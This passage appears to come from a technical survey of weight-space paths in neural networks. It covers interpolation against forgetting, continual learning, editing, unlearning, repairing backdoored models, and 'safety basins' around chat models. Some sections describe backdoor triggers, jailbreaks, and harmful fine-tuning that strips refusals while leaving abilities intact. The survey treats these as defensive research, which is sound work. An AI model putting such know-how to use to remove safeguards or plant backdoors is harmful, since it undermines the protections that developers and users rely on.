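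*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach outside language models, mixing two models that generate traffic scenes for testing self-driving cars. One favours dangerous behaviour by other drivers and the other favours realism, and α sets the balance.

### Compared with stopping early or a lower learning rate

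Stopping early and lowering the learning rate also limit how much a model changes. Stopping early gives a point on the path that training took, which is usually curved, while interpolation gives a point on the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights. Training tends to reduce the loss along its steepest directions first, but interpolation scales the change in every weight by the same factor.

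Neither early stopping nor interpolation is better in every case. Suppose that fine-tuning moves two weights, x and y, from 0 towards 1, and that the new-task loss is 10(1 − x)² + (1 − y)². If gradient descent with very small steps stops when y = 0.2, x has already reached about 0.89 and the loss has fallen by 93%. Interpolation reaches the same loss at α = 0.74, where both weights are 0.74. If the harm to the old task is x² + y², stopping early does 42% of the harm of full fine-tuning and interpolation does 54%. If the harm is 10x² + y², stopping early does 73% and interpolation still does 54%. Interpolation is therefore better when the old task is most sensitive to the weights that training changes first.

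Interpolation has done well in direct comparisons. Besides Lin and colleagues' result, Wortsman and colleagues found no learning rate, number of epochs or other training setting that matched the best trade-offs from WiSE-FT. Only another form of weight averaging, a running average during training, did as well. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor guide to choosing a learning rate. Two rates a factor of ten apart gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their accuracies on the altered test sets differed by up to 8 points.

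A lower learning rate reduces forgetting in language models. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained models with 6 million weights on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they all reached the same loss. Lower fine-tuning rates preserved more English, with diminishing returns, but the number of steps needed grew in inverse proportion to the rate. Replaying data from the original training allowed a high rate without the extra forgetting.

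In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), however, a uniformly lower learning rate reduced forgetting but left accuracy on the new task uncompetitive. The paper instead uses small steps on batches with high loss, where an update is most likely to damage old abilities, and larger steps once the loss has fallen.

It makes sense to try interpolation before tuning the learning rate, because each new α requires only an evaluation, while each new learning rate requires a training run. Interpolation also combines well with early stopping. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) mixes an early checkpoint with a late one from the same fine-tuning run, to keep the variety of the early model's solutions and the late model's higher accuracy on a first attempt.

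## Using paths to add tasks, edit facts and remove learned data

Choosing α limits the damage from one finished update, but many models are changed repeatedly. They learn one task after another, have single facts corrected, or must lose what they learned from data that should not have been used. Researchers have used low-loss paths in methods for all three. These methods mostly aim to preserve accuracy on old tasks, unrelated inputs or retained data, and the experiments do not measure refusal of harmful requests.

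### Sequential and joint training

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, compared two ways of learning a second task. They first trained a network on task 1, giving θ₁. They then trained one copy of it on task 2 alone, giving θ_seq, and another on both tasks together, giving θ_joint. Only θ_seq forgot much of task 1.

The loss on task 1 stays low along the straight line from θ₁ to θ_joint, and the loss on task 2 stays low along the straight line from θ_seq to θ_joint. Along the straight line from θ₁ to θ_seq, the loss on task 1 rises, which reflects forgetting but not necessarily a barrier.

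After five tasks, the network trained in sequence was closer to θ₁ than the jointly trained one but much worse at task 1, so distance from θ₁ did not show which network had forgotten more. Near a minimum, a change u to the weights raises the loss by about ½uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian, so the increase depends on the direction of the change as well as its length. Moving 5 units in a direction with a curvature of 0.01 adds about 0.125 to the loss, while moving 1 unit in a direction with a curvature of 10 adds about 5.

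Mirzadeh and colleagues estimated the 50 directions of highest curvature around θ₁ for a small digit classifier. After five epochs of training per task, the step to θ_seq overlapped with these directions, while the step to θ_joint was almost at right angles to all of them. After 20 epochs, both steps started out in directions of low curvature, but θ_seq still forgot task 1. The curvature must have changed further along the line to θ_seq, so measuring it only at θ₁ would not have revealed the forgetting.

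The connection between joint and sequential solutions also has limits. When joint training began from different random weights, the connection disappeared on CIFAR-100 but remained on handwritten digits. In another test, task 1 was to recognise digits and task 2 was to recognise clothing. The joint and sequential solutions grew further apart as the researchers added more noise to the clothing images or randomised more labels. Mirzadeh and colleagues also assume that one network can solve all the tasks.

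### Training along the lines to earlier solutions

If joint training ends at a point with low-loss lines to the sequential solutions, it makes sense to search for such a point directly. Their algorithm, MC-SGD (mode connectivity SGD), does this for each new task:

1. Train the current network, θ_old, on the new task alone to get θ_new.
2. Search for a network w that minimises the sum, over a few values of α, of L_old(θ_old + α(w − θ_old)) + L_new(θ_new + α(w − θ_new)).
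3. Make w the current network and move on to the next task.

The old data are no longer available in full, so L_old is computed on a small stored set containing one example per class from each earlier task. Five evenly spaced values of α were enough.

If each loss is exactly quadratic, with its minimum at the start of its line, measuring the losses at points inside the lines gives the same best w as measuring them only at w. A fraction α of the way to w, each loss has risen by α² times its full rise, so averaging over the line multiplies both rises by one third and leaves the best w unchanged. The extra points help when there is a bump along the way, or when the few stored examples put the minimum in the wrong place.

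The table shows average accuracy after 20 tasks. Each digit task either shuffles the pixels in a new fixed order or rotates the images by a new angle. Each CIFAR-100 task has five of the 100 classes. EWC penalises changes to weights with high curvature. Stable SGD uses a falling learning rate and dropout.

| Method | Shuffled digits | Rotated digits | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | 44.4% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
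| EWC | 70.7% | 48.5% | 42.7% |
| Replay of stored examples | 72.4% | 69.2% | 46.9% |
| Stable SGD | 80.1% | 70.8% | 59.9% |
| MC-SGD | 85.3% | 82.3% | 63.3% |
| Joint training | 89.5% | 89.8% | 68.8% |

MC-SGD uses the Stable SGD settings to train θ_new, so Stable SGD is the closest comparison. MC-SGD beats it by 3 to 12 points, but Stable SGD stores no old examples. No row in the table combines the Stable SGD settings with ordinary replay, so the table does not separate the benefit of the linear paths from that of the stored examples. With MC-SGD, accuracy on earlier tasks also fell by an average of 6 to 8 points from its peak, and accuracy on any one task could have fallen much further.

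Networks trained with ordinary replay can overfit a small store of old images. Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) studied this problem in *Rehearsal revealed*, storing 50 or 100 images per task. On the line from the network after task 1 to the network after task 2, the test loss on task 1 rose steadily with no bump, including in all 100 repeats on small ImageNet photographs. The new network therefore stayed in the old basin or at its edge, but it fitted the stored images much better than fresh images from the same task.

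The training path may explain this. It first headed towards the solution for task 2 alone, then turned and followed a ridge where the loss on the stored images is high. Near that ridge, loss on the stored images poorly predicts loss on the rest of the old task's data. An update that just meets its tolerance on replayed examples may exceed it on other old-task examples, so the final test needs old-task data that the method has not replayed.

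*Continual Learning Beyond a Single Model* (Doan, Mirzadeh and Farajtabar, 2022) extended MC-SGD from single networks to small regions, each a triangle with three networks as its corners. Training lowers the loss of random mixes of the three networks, and their average serves as the model. For each new task, the method trains a new triangle and adjusts it so that mixes of its corners with the previous triangle's average do well on the stored examples.

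| Method, after 20 tasks | Rotated digits | CIFAR-100 | Cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-SGD | 81.9% | 58.2% | 1 |
| One MC-SGD network, about three times the cost | 83.7% | 60.6% | about 3 |
| Three MC-SGD networks, predictions averaged | 83.6% | 64.1% | 3 |
| Triangle | 86.7% | 61.7% | about 1 |

The triangle did better than the larger single network on both sets of tasks and took about a third of the computation to run, not counting training. But three separate networks did best on CIFAR-100. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that tying the networks together can leave less capacity for new tasks and that their method still needs stored examples.

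### Keeping part of every update

*Task Vector Descent* does not use stored data. It trains a model on a run of batches from one source, such as one book or one type of puzzle, and then sets the weights to a point only a fraction α of the way from their values before the run to their values after it. It interpolates the optimizer state by the same fraction. Training on the next source starts from there. The method applies the same interpolation as WiSE-FT, but after every source instead of once.

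Keeping only part of each update helped more when the model trained on longer runs of the same kind of data. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights trained on ten kinds of text, in runs of 512 batches of one kind. Keeping the whole of each update improved its average prediction across the ten by 0.386 bits per token. Keeping 60% improved it by 0.463, while lowering the learning rate to 60% and keeping the whole update improved it by only 0.412. When the source changed after every batch, keeping the whole update was best. In a test on four kinds of puzzle, with runs of 32 examples of one kind, a 3-billion-weight model increased the share of puzzles it solved in at least one of four attempts by 41.5 percentage points with α = 0.4 and 30.4 with the full update.

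Partial updates help when the full update overshoots the point of lowest average loss along its line. In a test on 200 books, partial updates did worse than full ones at the lowest learning rate, where full updates presumably overshot little. At a rate four times as high, partial updates with α = 0.4 gave a 12% larger improvement than full updates at their best rate. The method also improved training from random weights, so it does not depend on a pretrained model, though ordinary training on thoroughly mixed data still did better.

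Models that share a starting point can still have a barrier between them after very long training. Accuracy on school maths problems changed smoothly along the line between a small instruction-following model and copies of it fine-tuned on maths for up to 20,000 steps. But the line from Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on about 5.5 trillion further tokens, had a severe barrier at all three sizes tested. In the 7-billion-weight pair, the two models solved 63.4% and 68.8% of a set of programming problems, while the mixture at α = 0.4 solved 18.2%. The mixture averaged 43.8% on general tests, compared with 68.8% and 65.1% for the two models.

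None of these methods sets a guaranteed limit on forgetting, which is the aim of certified continual learning.

### Editing one layer

An edit changes a narrow behaviour, such as the name a language model gives for the current prime minister, without retraining the whole model. *Edit at your own risk* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) examined how edits affect the rest of an image model's behaviour.

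In one task, a classifier recognised vehicles on roads but often failed when the vehicles were on snow. The researchers took ImageNet photographs and replaced the road with a snow texture. They trained one layer to give the same output for the altered photograph as for the original. If the two outputs match exactly, the later layers receive the same input, so the prediction is the same. They tested the classifier on real photographs of vehicles on snow.

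Single-layer interpolation fine-tunes the weights W of one layer into W′, then replaces them with (1 − α)W + αW′, leaving the other layers unchanged. If the edited layer is the last one, the outputs change linearly with α. Cross-entropy is convex in the outputs, so there is no loss barrier along the path. This isn't guaranteed for earlier layers, so the loss along the path has to be measured.

Accuracy on ImageNet generally fell as accuracy on the edit rose, but a model with half of the edit's gain in accuracy usually had less than half of the loss on ImageNet. This held for the snow task and for three tasks on which the original CLIP model was weak: reading handwritten digits, reading house numbers and estimating distances from a car.

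For both kinds of digits, fine-tuning the whole model and interpolating gave a better trade-off with ImageNet accuracy than changing one layer, but for distances, editing a single later layer could do better. The best layer also depended on the task, so the layer, like α, is a setting to choose by testing.

Every editing method Brown and colleagues tried made the models less accurate on blurred or otherwise corrupted images, a harm that may not show up in ordinary test accuracy. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, some single-layer edits of CLIP kept more accuracy than whole-model fine-tuning, but for the digit tasks this was true only near the fully edited end of the line.

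### Edits that leave stored facts alone

Another approach restricts the update in advance and does not search along a line. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to add facts in several languages to language models, one batch after another. Its method, LangEdit, treats a feed-forward weight matrix W as a lookup table. A key vector k represents a subject and a relation, such as the Space Needle and its location, and the product Wk represents the answer.

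LangEdit projects each update onto the null space of the protected facts' keys, which consists of the directions at right angles to all of those keys. If K is the matrix of protected keys, a projected update ΔW satisfies ΔW K = 0. Then (W + ΔW)K = WK, so the layer gives the same output for every protected fact. For example, if the only protected key is (1, 0), the update can change only the second column of W. It can still produce any output for a new fact with the key (0.8, 0.6), but it must be larger because it acts only on the 0.6 component. It cannot change the output for a new fact with the key (1, 0).

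If the projection makes ΔW K = 0, then αΔW K = 0 for every α, so the layer's output for the protected facts stays constant along the whole line from the original weights to the edited ones. This holds only for the keys in K, and only while those keys stay the same. LangEdit changes several consecutive layers, and an edit to an early layer can change the keys that reach a later one. It also uses an approximate null space. The algebra therefore gives good reason to expect little damage, but it does not guarantee that the model's answers will stay the same.

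Sun and colleagues tested LangEdit on three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights, making up to 2,400 edits in six languages. Compared with earlier methods, it improved the accuracy of the edits by up to 2.2 points and performance on general language tasks by up to 5.65 points. They tested each edited model, the endpoint of the update, on the new questions, rephrased versions and unrelated questions. LangEdit limits the update without using the loss along a path. So do two of the methods they compared it with, PRUNE and RECT, which restrain how much edits disturb the weights. An editor could do both by projecting the update first and then testing a few values of α.

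### Unlearning along a curve

The goal of machine unlearning is to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. Retraining without that data is the reliable way to do this, but it takes a lot of compute, so most methods adjust the existing model. A path for unlearning must keep the loss low on the retained data and high on the forgotten data.

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, state this for a path γ(t) between two unlearned models, θ₁ and θ₂:

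L_retain(γ(t)) ≤ (1 − t)L_retain(θ₁) + tL_retain(θ₂)

L_forget(γ(t)) ≥ (1 − t)L_forget(θ₁) + tL_forget(θ₂)

A barrier on the retained data is a rise in loss along the path, as usual, but a barrier on the forgotten data is a fall in loss, where the model fits that data again.

Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, use a path to do the unlearning. It starts at the original model and ends at a model from any existing unlearning method. One such method fine-tunes on the data to be forgotten and subtracts the resulting task vector, but the subtraction also tends to damage other knowledge. Shi and Wang train a Bézier curve, as Garipov and colleagues did, and adjust its bend to minimise the average over random t of

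L_retain(γ(t)) − βL_forget(γ(t)).

The number β sets how strongly the method pushes for forgetting. Pushing as hard as possible would be a mistake, because a network that has never seen certain photographs of cats still recognises most of them, so getting them all wrong would show that the model had been altered. Shi and Wang therefore set a target for accuracy on the forgotten images, which is the original model's accuracy on new images if the forgotten ones were chosen at random, and zero if they make up a whole class. If forgetting has reached its target, β is 0 for that batch. Otherwise, β is 0.1 if performance has worsened more on the retained data than on the forgotten data, relative to their targets, and 0.5 if it has not.

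To pick a model, they test t = 0.75 and t = 1 and estimate where between them the accuracies come closest to the targets. The best point lay between these values in all their experiments. To find a usable range, they test 20 points along the whole curve, fit a smooth line through the results and keep every t whose accuracies are closer to the targets than those at the end of the curve. The model's owner can then favour stronger forgetting or better retention without retraining. Both procedures estimate accuracy between tested points, so the chosen model still needs a direct test.

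The table shows results for making a CIFAR-10 network forget a random 10% of its training images. NegGrad+ is an existing method that lowers the loss on retained data while raising it on forgotten data. The gap is the average difference from retraining on four measures: the three accuracies shown and a score for how hard it is to work out which images the model was trained on.

| Method | Forgotten images | Retained images | New images | Average gap, in points | Minutes |
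|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 89.5% | 100.0% | 89.6% | 0 | 105.7 |
| Subtracting a task vector | 97.6% | 99.1% | 88.5% | 6.10 | 0.7 |
| NegGrad+ | 93.0% | 98.6% | 89.3% | 2.97 | 3.0 |
| Curve ending at NegGrad+ | 89.7% | 98.7% | 89.1% | 1.00 | 6.8 |

The curve came much closer to retraining in about a fifteenth of the time. It also improved on each of the seven unlearning methods that Shi and Wang tried as endpoints, cutting their gaps by 39% to 66%. A poor endpoint still led to a mediocre result. The curve ending at the worst of the seven had a gap of 3.45.

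The case for curves was weaker on a larger network. For an image transformer that had to forget a random 10% of its training images, the curve left a gap of 0.65 and took about 103 minutes, while subtracting a task vector left a gap of 1.04 and took one minute. Part of the computation for a curve goes into training its bend. Shi and Wang reduce this part by updating only the weight matrices that matter to the forgotten data but matter little to the retained data.

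Shi and Wang also offer a theoretical argument for having many models to choose from. The best number of epochs for forgetting a training example varies between examples. They calculate that ten epochs and 100 examples would require about 3 × 10⁹⁹ separate models to be 95% sure that at least one of them suits every example. Their formula follows if each example's best stopping time is independent and equally likely to be any epoch, which is a pessimistic assumption for similar images. A curve contains infinitely many models, but it doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because none of them has to suit all 100 examples.

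### Unlearning in language models

Cheng and Amiri connected pairs of language models with paths. Both models in a pair had unlearned the same material, such as books, news articles or knowledge useful for cyberattacks. They started from the same original model but differed in their random seed, training procedure or unlearning method. Cheng and Amiri tested 16 points on each path. For their summary figures, they used the forgetting scores to measure the barrier relative to the worse of the two models.

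Smooth paths were common. The largest barrier was 18.1 for a 1-billion-weight model that had to forget 1% of its data, and zero for an 8-billion-weight model that had to forget 10%. But the larger models had unlearned badly, so the smooth path connected two poor models. A low barrier means that the models along a path are about as good as those at its ends, which is of little use when the ends are not good enough.

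Barriers were higher when the two models in a pair were trained differently. The largest barriers averaged between 1.2 and 3.0 when both models learned in the same way, 8.8 when only one saw its examples in a planned order, and 8.1 when only one used a training method based on curvature as well as slope. Two developers who use the same unlearning loss could therefore still end up with models separated by a high barrier if their training procedures differ.

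For one method applied to news articles, scores for forgetting and retention hardly changed along the curve, but the score for privacy leakage, which is best near zero, ranged from about −100 to 100. Choosing a point by its forgetting and retention scores alone could therefore give a model that reveals a great deal about what was in its training data.

On the straight line from the original model to an unlearned one, the model behaved like the original for much of the way, and forgetting then set in over a short stretch. The model lost word-for-word recall of the text before it lost knowledge of the content. If someone picks a small α to protect other abilities, the mixture may therefore stop reproducing a passage but still answer questions about it, so a test for copied text is not enough.

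Cheng and Amiri also tested lines between unlearned models and models retrained without the data. Only one method, NPO, produced models smoothly connected to the retrained ones on the forgetting scores. Following Lubana and colleagues, they conclude that the other methods forget by a different mechanism. But as with image and text classifiers, neither a barrier nor a smooth line is enough to show whether two models work alike.

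Averaging models from the curve may make unlearning harder to undo. Cheng and Amiri averaged five models, three from along a curve and the two at its ends, and then fine-tuned the result on ordinary Wikipedia text. Such training can bring back unlearned knowledge about cyberattacks, even though the text is unrelated. The averaged model regained much less of this knowledge than a model from the standard method. Before the fine-tuning, the averaged model answered 21.5% of questions about cyberattacks correctly, against 24.1% for the standard method. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so the difference means little.

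They also suggest that barriers can indicate how hard a set of data is to forget. The largest barrier was 10.3 for an easy set, 18.1 for an ordinary one and 18.5 for a hard one. The measure therefore mainly separates easy sets from the rest.

### Repairing tampered models

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photograph, and then gives the answer an attacker chose. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor because the test data don't contain the trigger. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao and colleagues (2020) repaired such models by training a path on a limited number of clean examples and replacing the tampered model with one from the path. This worked better than several other repair methods, and it also repaired models into which an attacker had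 injected errors.

The formula for a Bézier curve helps explain how this can work. At t = 0.5, each end contributes a quarter of the weights and the bend contributes half. Training on clean examples adjusts the bend to improve accuracy on clean inputs, but nothing in the loss favors preserving the response to the trigger. A model in the middle can therefore stay accurate and lose the backdoor, while models near a tampered end are likely to keep it.

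The loss doesn't penalise the response to the trigger either, so the response may remain. Lubana and colleagues later found a similar problem: their box-trained networks often kept using the box after fine-tuning on clean images. Their remedy was to create a loss barrier deliberately, which requires knowing what the box looks like, whereas training a path on clean data can be done without knowing the trigger.

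Zhao and colleagues also found that a path can be flat for ordinary inputs but have a barrier for inputs altered by evasion attacks, which make small changes to an input to fool a normal model. On paths trained with the standard loss, the loss on attacked inputs rose between the ends. It was highly correlated with how sharply the loss curves when the input changes, rather than the weights. A model from the middle of a repair path could therefore be free of its backdoor but more vulnerable to evasion attacks, so it needs to be tested against them too. If the trigger is known, measuring its success rate at several points on the path shows where the repair worked. Clean accuracy can't confirm that a backdoor with an unknown trigger has gone.

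## Measuring the region in which a language model stays safe

A developer who wants to update a chat model needs to know how far its weights can move before it stops refusing harmful requests. Researchers have tried to measure this distance by shifting the weights in chosen directions and prompting the model at each step. Most of these experiments measured refusal, and some also measured accuracy on ordinary tasks or loss on ordinary text.

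### The safety landscape

This line of work began when Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, mapped the surroundings of four open chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a random number for every weight, then rescale the numbers in each layer until they are as large overall as the layer's own weights. The result is a direction, d.
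2. Build the model θ + αd at 20 steps between α = −0.5 and α = 0.5. An α of 0.1 changes each layer by 10% of its size.
3. Ask each model 80 harmful questions from AdvBench, and count an answer as unsafe if it contains no stock phrase of refusal.
4. Plot the rate of unsafe answers against α.

The rate hardly changed close to the original weights, but further out it jumped almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues named the flat stretch a safety basin and found one around each of the four models. The shape was similar with a second set of questions and when a separate language model judged the answers. The 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight one.

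Outside the basin, the answers counted as unsafe are either fluent answers to harmful requests or nonsense. In one random direction, LLaMA2 fluently answered a request for a tutorial on computer viruses at α = −0.25, still refused at α = 0.25, and produced nonsense at both ends of the range. The phrase detector counts nonsense as unsafe because it contains no refusal phrase, although the model is broken rather than compliant. The detector also made the opposite error with the original LLaMA2, before safety training. That model sometimes repeated its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the detector mistook this for a refusal.

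### VISAGE as a forecast

The VISAGE score summarizes the plot in one number. If S(α) is the percentage of unsafe answers at α, VISAGE is the average of 100 − S(α) over α from −0.5 to 0.5 and over three random directions. A model that refused every request at every point would score 100.

The published formula also leaves out points where S is 100. Suppose a model refuses everything up to 0.2 on either side and nothing beyond. The average over the whole range is 40, but the average over the points the formula keeps is 100. A basin half as wide would also score 100. Read literally, VISAGE measures how safe the model is inside its basin, not how wide the basin is. Peng and colleagues describe it as an average depth and suggest separate measures of width for future work.

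To test whether VISAGE predicts the loss of safety, the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on small sets of harmful examples. The table shows the share of the 520 AdvBench questions that each model answered unsafely.

| Model | VISAGE | Before fine-tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

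The model with the higher score stayed slightly safer, but this is weak evidence that the score predicts safety. With only two models, a random guess would get the order right half the time, and the unsafe rates before fine-tuning give the same order without any perturbation. Fine-tuning on ten examples also made both models far more unsafe than any sensible tolerance would allow. Elsewhere the same paper reports Vicuna's score as 77.4, and the difference between Vicuna's two reported scores is a third of the gap between the two models.

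The score also depends on the system prompt. The score of Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 fell from 74.1 to 20.8 when Peng and colleagues removed its default prompt, so the safe region depends on both the model and its prompt. The score depends on the questions too. Four of six jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around refusals) worked on the original LLaMA2, but some slightly perturbed copies resisted them much better, so the original model at the centre of a safety basin is not always the safest point in it.

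Later work has used VISAGE to compare finished models. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a score of 56.1 for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B after its own repair method, higher than with any alternative it tested. The score measures how well the repaired model withstands random noise but does not show how it would respond to further fine-tuning.

### Basins for several abilities

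*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* extended the maps to general knowledge, mathematics and code, using the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B. The researchers added random noise of the same typical size, σ, to every weight instead of scaling the noise to each layer. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's score on programming problems along one random direction.

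| Noise size σ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 88% | 89% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 45% | 0% |

Refusal stayed perfect up to a noise size of 0.001, and the scores for mathematics and general knowledge did not change up to 0.0015. The paper's description of scores inside a basin as literally unchanged is accurate for these small noise sizes, but the coding score had already dropped 8 points at 0.003, the value the paper mostly uses as the basin's size.

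In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin, and the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the general-knowledge basin, so a change to the model's weights could remove refusals without noticeably lowering its knowledge scores.

The researchers also sampled many random directions around Qwen2.5-7B and concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of all directions keep the refusal score perfect. The paper gives the noise size for this test as 0.01 in one place and as at most 0.003 in another. The smaller value is more plausible, because the coding score was already zero at 0.006. With either value, the result doesn't rule out a lower refusal score in almost 10% of directions.

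Basins grow with model size. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights had a smooth landscape without a clear basin, while the 32B version's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7B version's. These widths are given as σ, the noise per weight. The total distance is σ times the square root of the number of weights, so the 32B basin is about four times as wide as the 7B basin in straight-line distance.

The effect of longer training is less clear. In the same paper, the basin of a small GPT-2 model widened as pretraining went on. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports the opposite trend, with noise of a fixed size worsening a model's text predictions more the longer it had been pretrained. Kwok and colleagues' results for fine-tuned language models also suggest that longer pretraining doesn't always make a model more robust.

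### Why scores look flat and likelihood does not

The flat floor appears when a benchmark marks each answer as right or wrong. When the researchers scored Qwen2.5-7B by the probability it gave to the right answers, the landscape was smooth and had no flat floor. They say this explains why Peng and colleagues, who used such a measure for general knowledge, saw abilities change gradually.

Suppose a model can begin its answer with either a refusal or an agreement, and always chooses the likelier one. If the probability of refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the cross-entropy loss on the refusal rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the model still refuses. Once the probability falls below 0.5, it complies. The refusal rate can therefore stay at 100% while the probability of refusal falls towards 0.5, so recording that probability as well would give some warning that the model is nearing the edge of the safe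 region.

The paper argues that this threshold effect is not the whole explanation. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B and nine noisy copies for a plan to hack a government database, with each model always choosing its most likely next token. All ten refused, though the wording varied and one copy offered advice on security instead. The noise evidently changed which tokens the model chose but not whether it refused. However, one request is little evidence, and each refusal could still have had its own margin.

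Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that performance on ordinary tasks varies within the low-loss region around a model's weights. They added noise of size 0.001 to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The share of noisy copies that beat the original on a given task grew with model size, and the copies that gained most on one task tended to get worse at others. Their method, RandOpt, keeps the best copies and combines their answers by voting.

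Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and achieved similar ones without changing the weights. They added a fixed random number to the score of each possible next token, kept the best sets of numbers and combined the resulting answers by vote. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on a set of maths problems from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise in the weights. Small changes to the weights act mainly by shifting these token scores. Dufour and colleagues did not test refusal, but their result suggests that a useful control for safety maps would be to add noise to the token scores alone and check whether the refusal rate has the same flat stretch. If it does, the map may mostly reflect how far the scores of tokens that lead to refusal exceed those of the alternatives.

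### The worst direction, and the directions of fine-tuning

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* also used gradients to find the most damaging direction, the one in which the loss rises fastest. In all three models, every ability had collapsed by the shortest distance plotted, so the plots do not show how small a change in this direction is enough to cause the collapse.

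Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. Refusals lasted about as far when Qwen2.5-7B's weights were moved towards another official version of the model as when they were moved in random directions. The basin was narrower towards a copy fine-tuned on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Refusals collapsed quickly towards a copy trained for ten steps on AdvBench, while performance on knowledge, mathematics and code held up.

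The paper compares the lengths of such updates with the size of the basin. For 7 billion weights, noise of 0.003 has a total length of about 251. One Alpaca update had a length of 3.14 and an AdvBench update had a length of 0.071, so the paper counts both as inside the basin. (It says the same of all common fine-tuning, although one reasoning model in its own table lies 359 from its starting point.)

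This comparison is misleading. Noise of size σ moves a model only about σ along any fixed direction, however many weights the model has. Noise of 0.003 moves the model a total distance of 251 because it makes a tiny move in each of 7 billion directions, but it moves the model only about 0.003 in the direction of the AdvBench update. The update moved the model about 24 times as far in that direction, so it could be harmful even though the noise is not.

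Suppose, for example, that the loss on refusals has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and is flat in all the others. Noise of 0.003 then raises the loss by an average of ½ × 1,000 × 0.003², or 0.0045, while a move of 0.071 in the curved direction raises it by about 2.5.

Random directions are useful for estimating how well a model tolerates changes unrelated to its training, such as rounding errors in the weights. But fine-tuning follows the gradient of a particular loss, and Peng and colleagues note that a random direction is almost perpendicular to the few directions in which training moves. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that even harmless examples make the weights drift towards dangerous directions.

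### Training a model to tolerate noise

If a wide basin protects a model, it makes sense to widen the basin during pretraining. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* proposes doing this with the Gaussian-augmented optimizer (GO). At each step, GO adds random noise to the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy weights and applies that gradient to the original ones. This lowers the average loss over a neighbourhood instead of the loss at a single point, with little extra computation per step.

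The researchers trained two GPT-2 models with 127 million weights on web text, one with GO and one with the standard optimizer AdamW. They then fine-tuned both on Alpaca with AdamW. The standard model's loss on web text rose from 2.94 to 3.49, and the GO model's rose from 2.97 to 3.37. The GO model started with a slightly higher loss but forgot about a quarter less. In a shorter set of runs, it learned the new task at almost the same rate as the standard model. Noise of 0.035 raised the GO model's loss from 3.11 to 3.52 and the standard model's from 3.05 to 7.41.

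The paper also treats the damage from random noise as an upper limit on the damage from harmless fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. Its own measurements contradict this for changes of equal length. Noise of 0.035 in a model of this size has a total length of about 394, but fine-tuning the standard model on C4, another collection of web text, raised its loss to 8.53 after moving the weights only about 3.9.

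Noise tolerance may still help predict which of two models will forget less. The experiment measured loss on ordinary text, so it is unknown whether GO preserves refusals. The researchers call for tests on models with billions of weights. They also derive a guarantee for models averaged over random noise, and this guarantee belongs with the other certified methods.

### Anchoring updates to the alignment direction

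*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a direction that comes from safety training. Many developers publish both a base model and an aligned model, which has been trained further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The alignment direction, d, is the aligned weights minus the base weights.

Yang and colleagues measured how far three aligned models could move along d, and along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, before they became unsafe. The two directions were almost perpendicular.

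| Model | Tolerated along d | Tolerated towards harmful fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call this shape a narrow safety basin and penalise any part of an update ΔW that does not lie along d:

L = L_task + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖², where C⊥ = I − d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

The matrix C⊥ removes the part of the update along d, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if a model has two weights, d is (1, 0) and the update is (0.3, 0.4), then C⊥ leaves (0, 0.4) and the penalty is 0.4²λ = 0.16λ. Values of λ from 0.1 to 10 worked well, but with larger values the model learned the new task less well.

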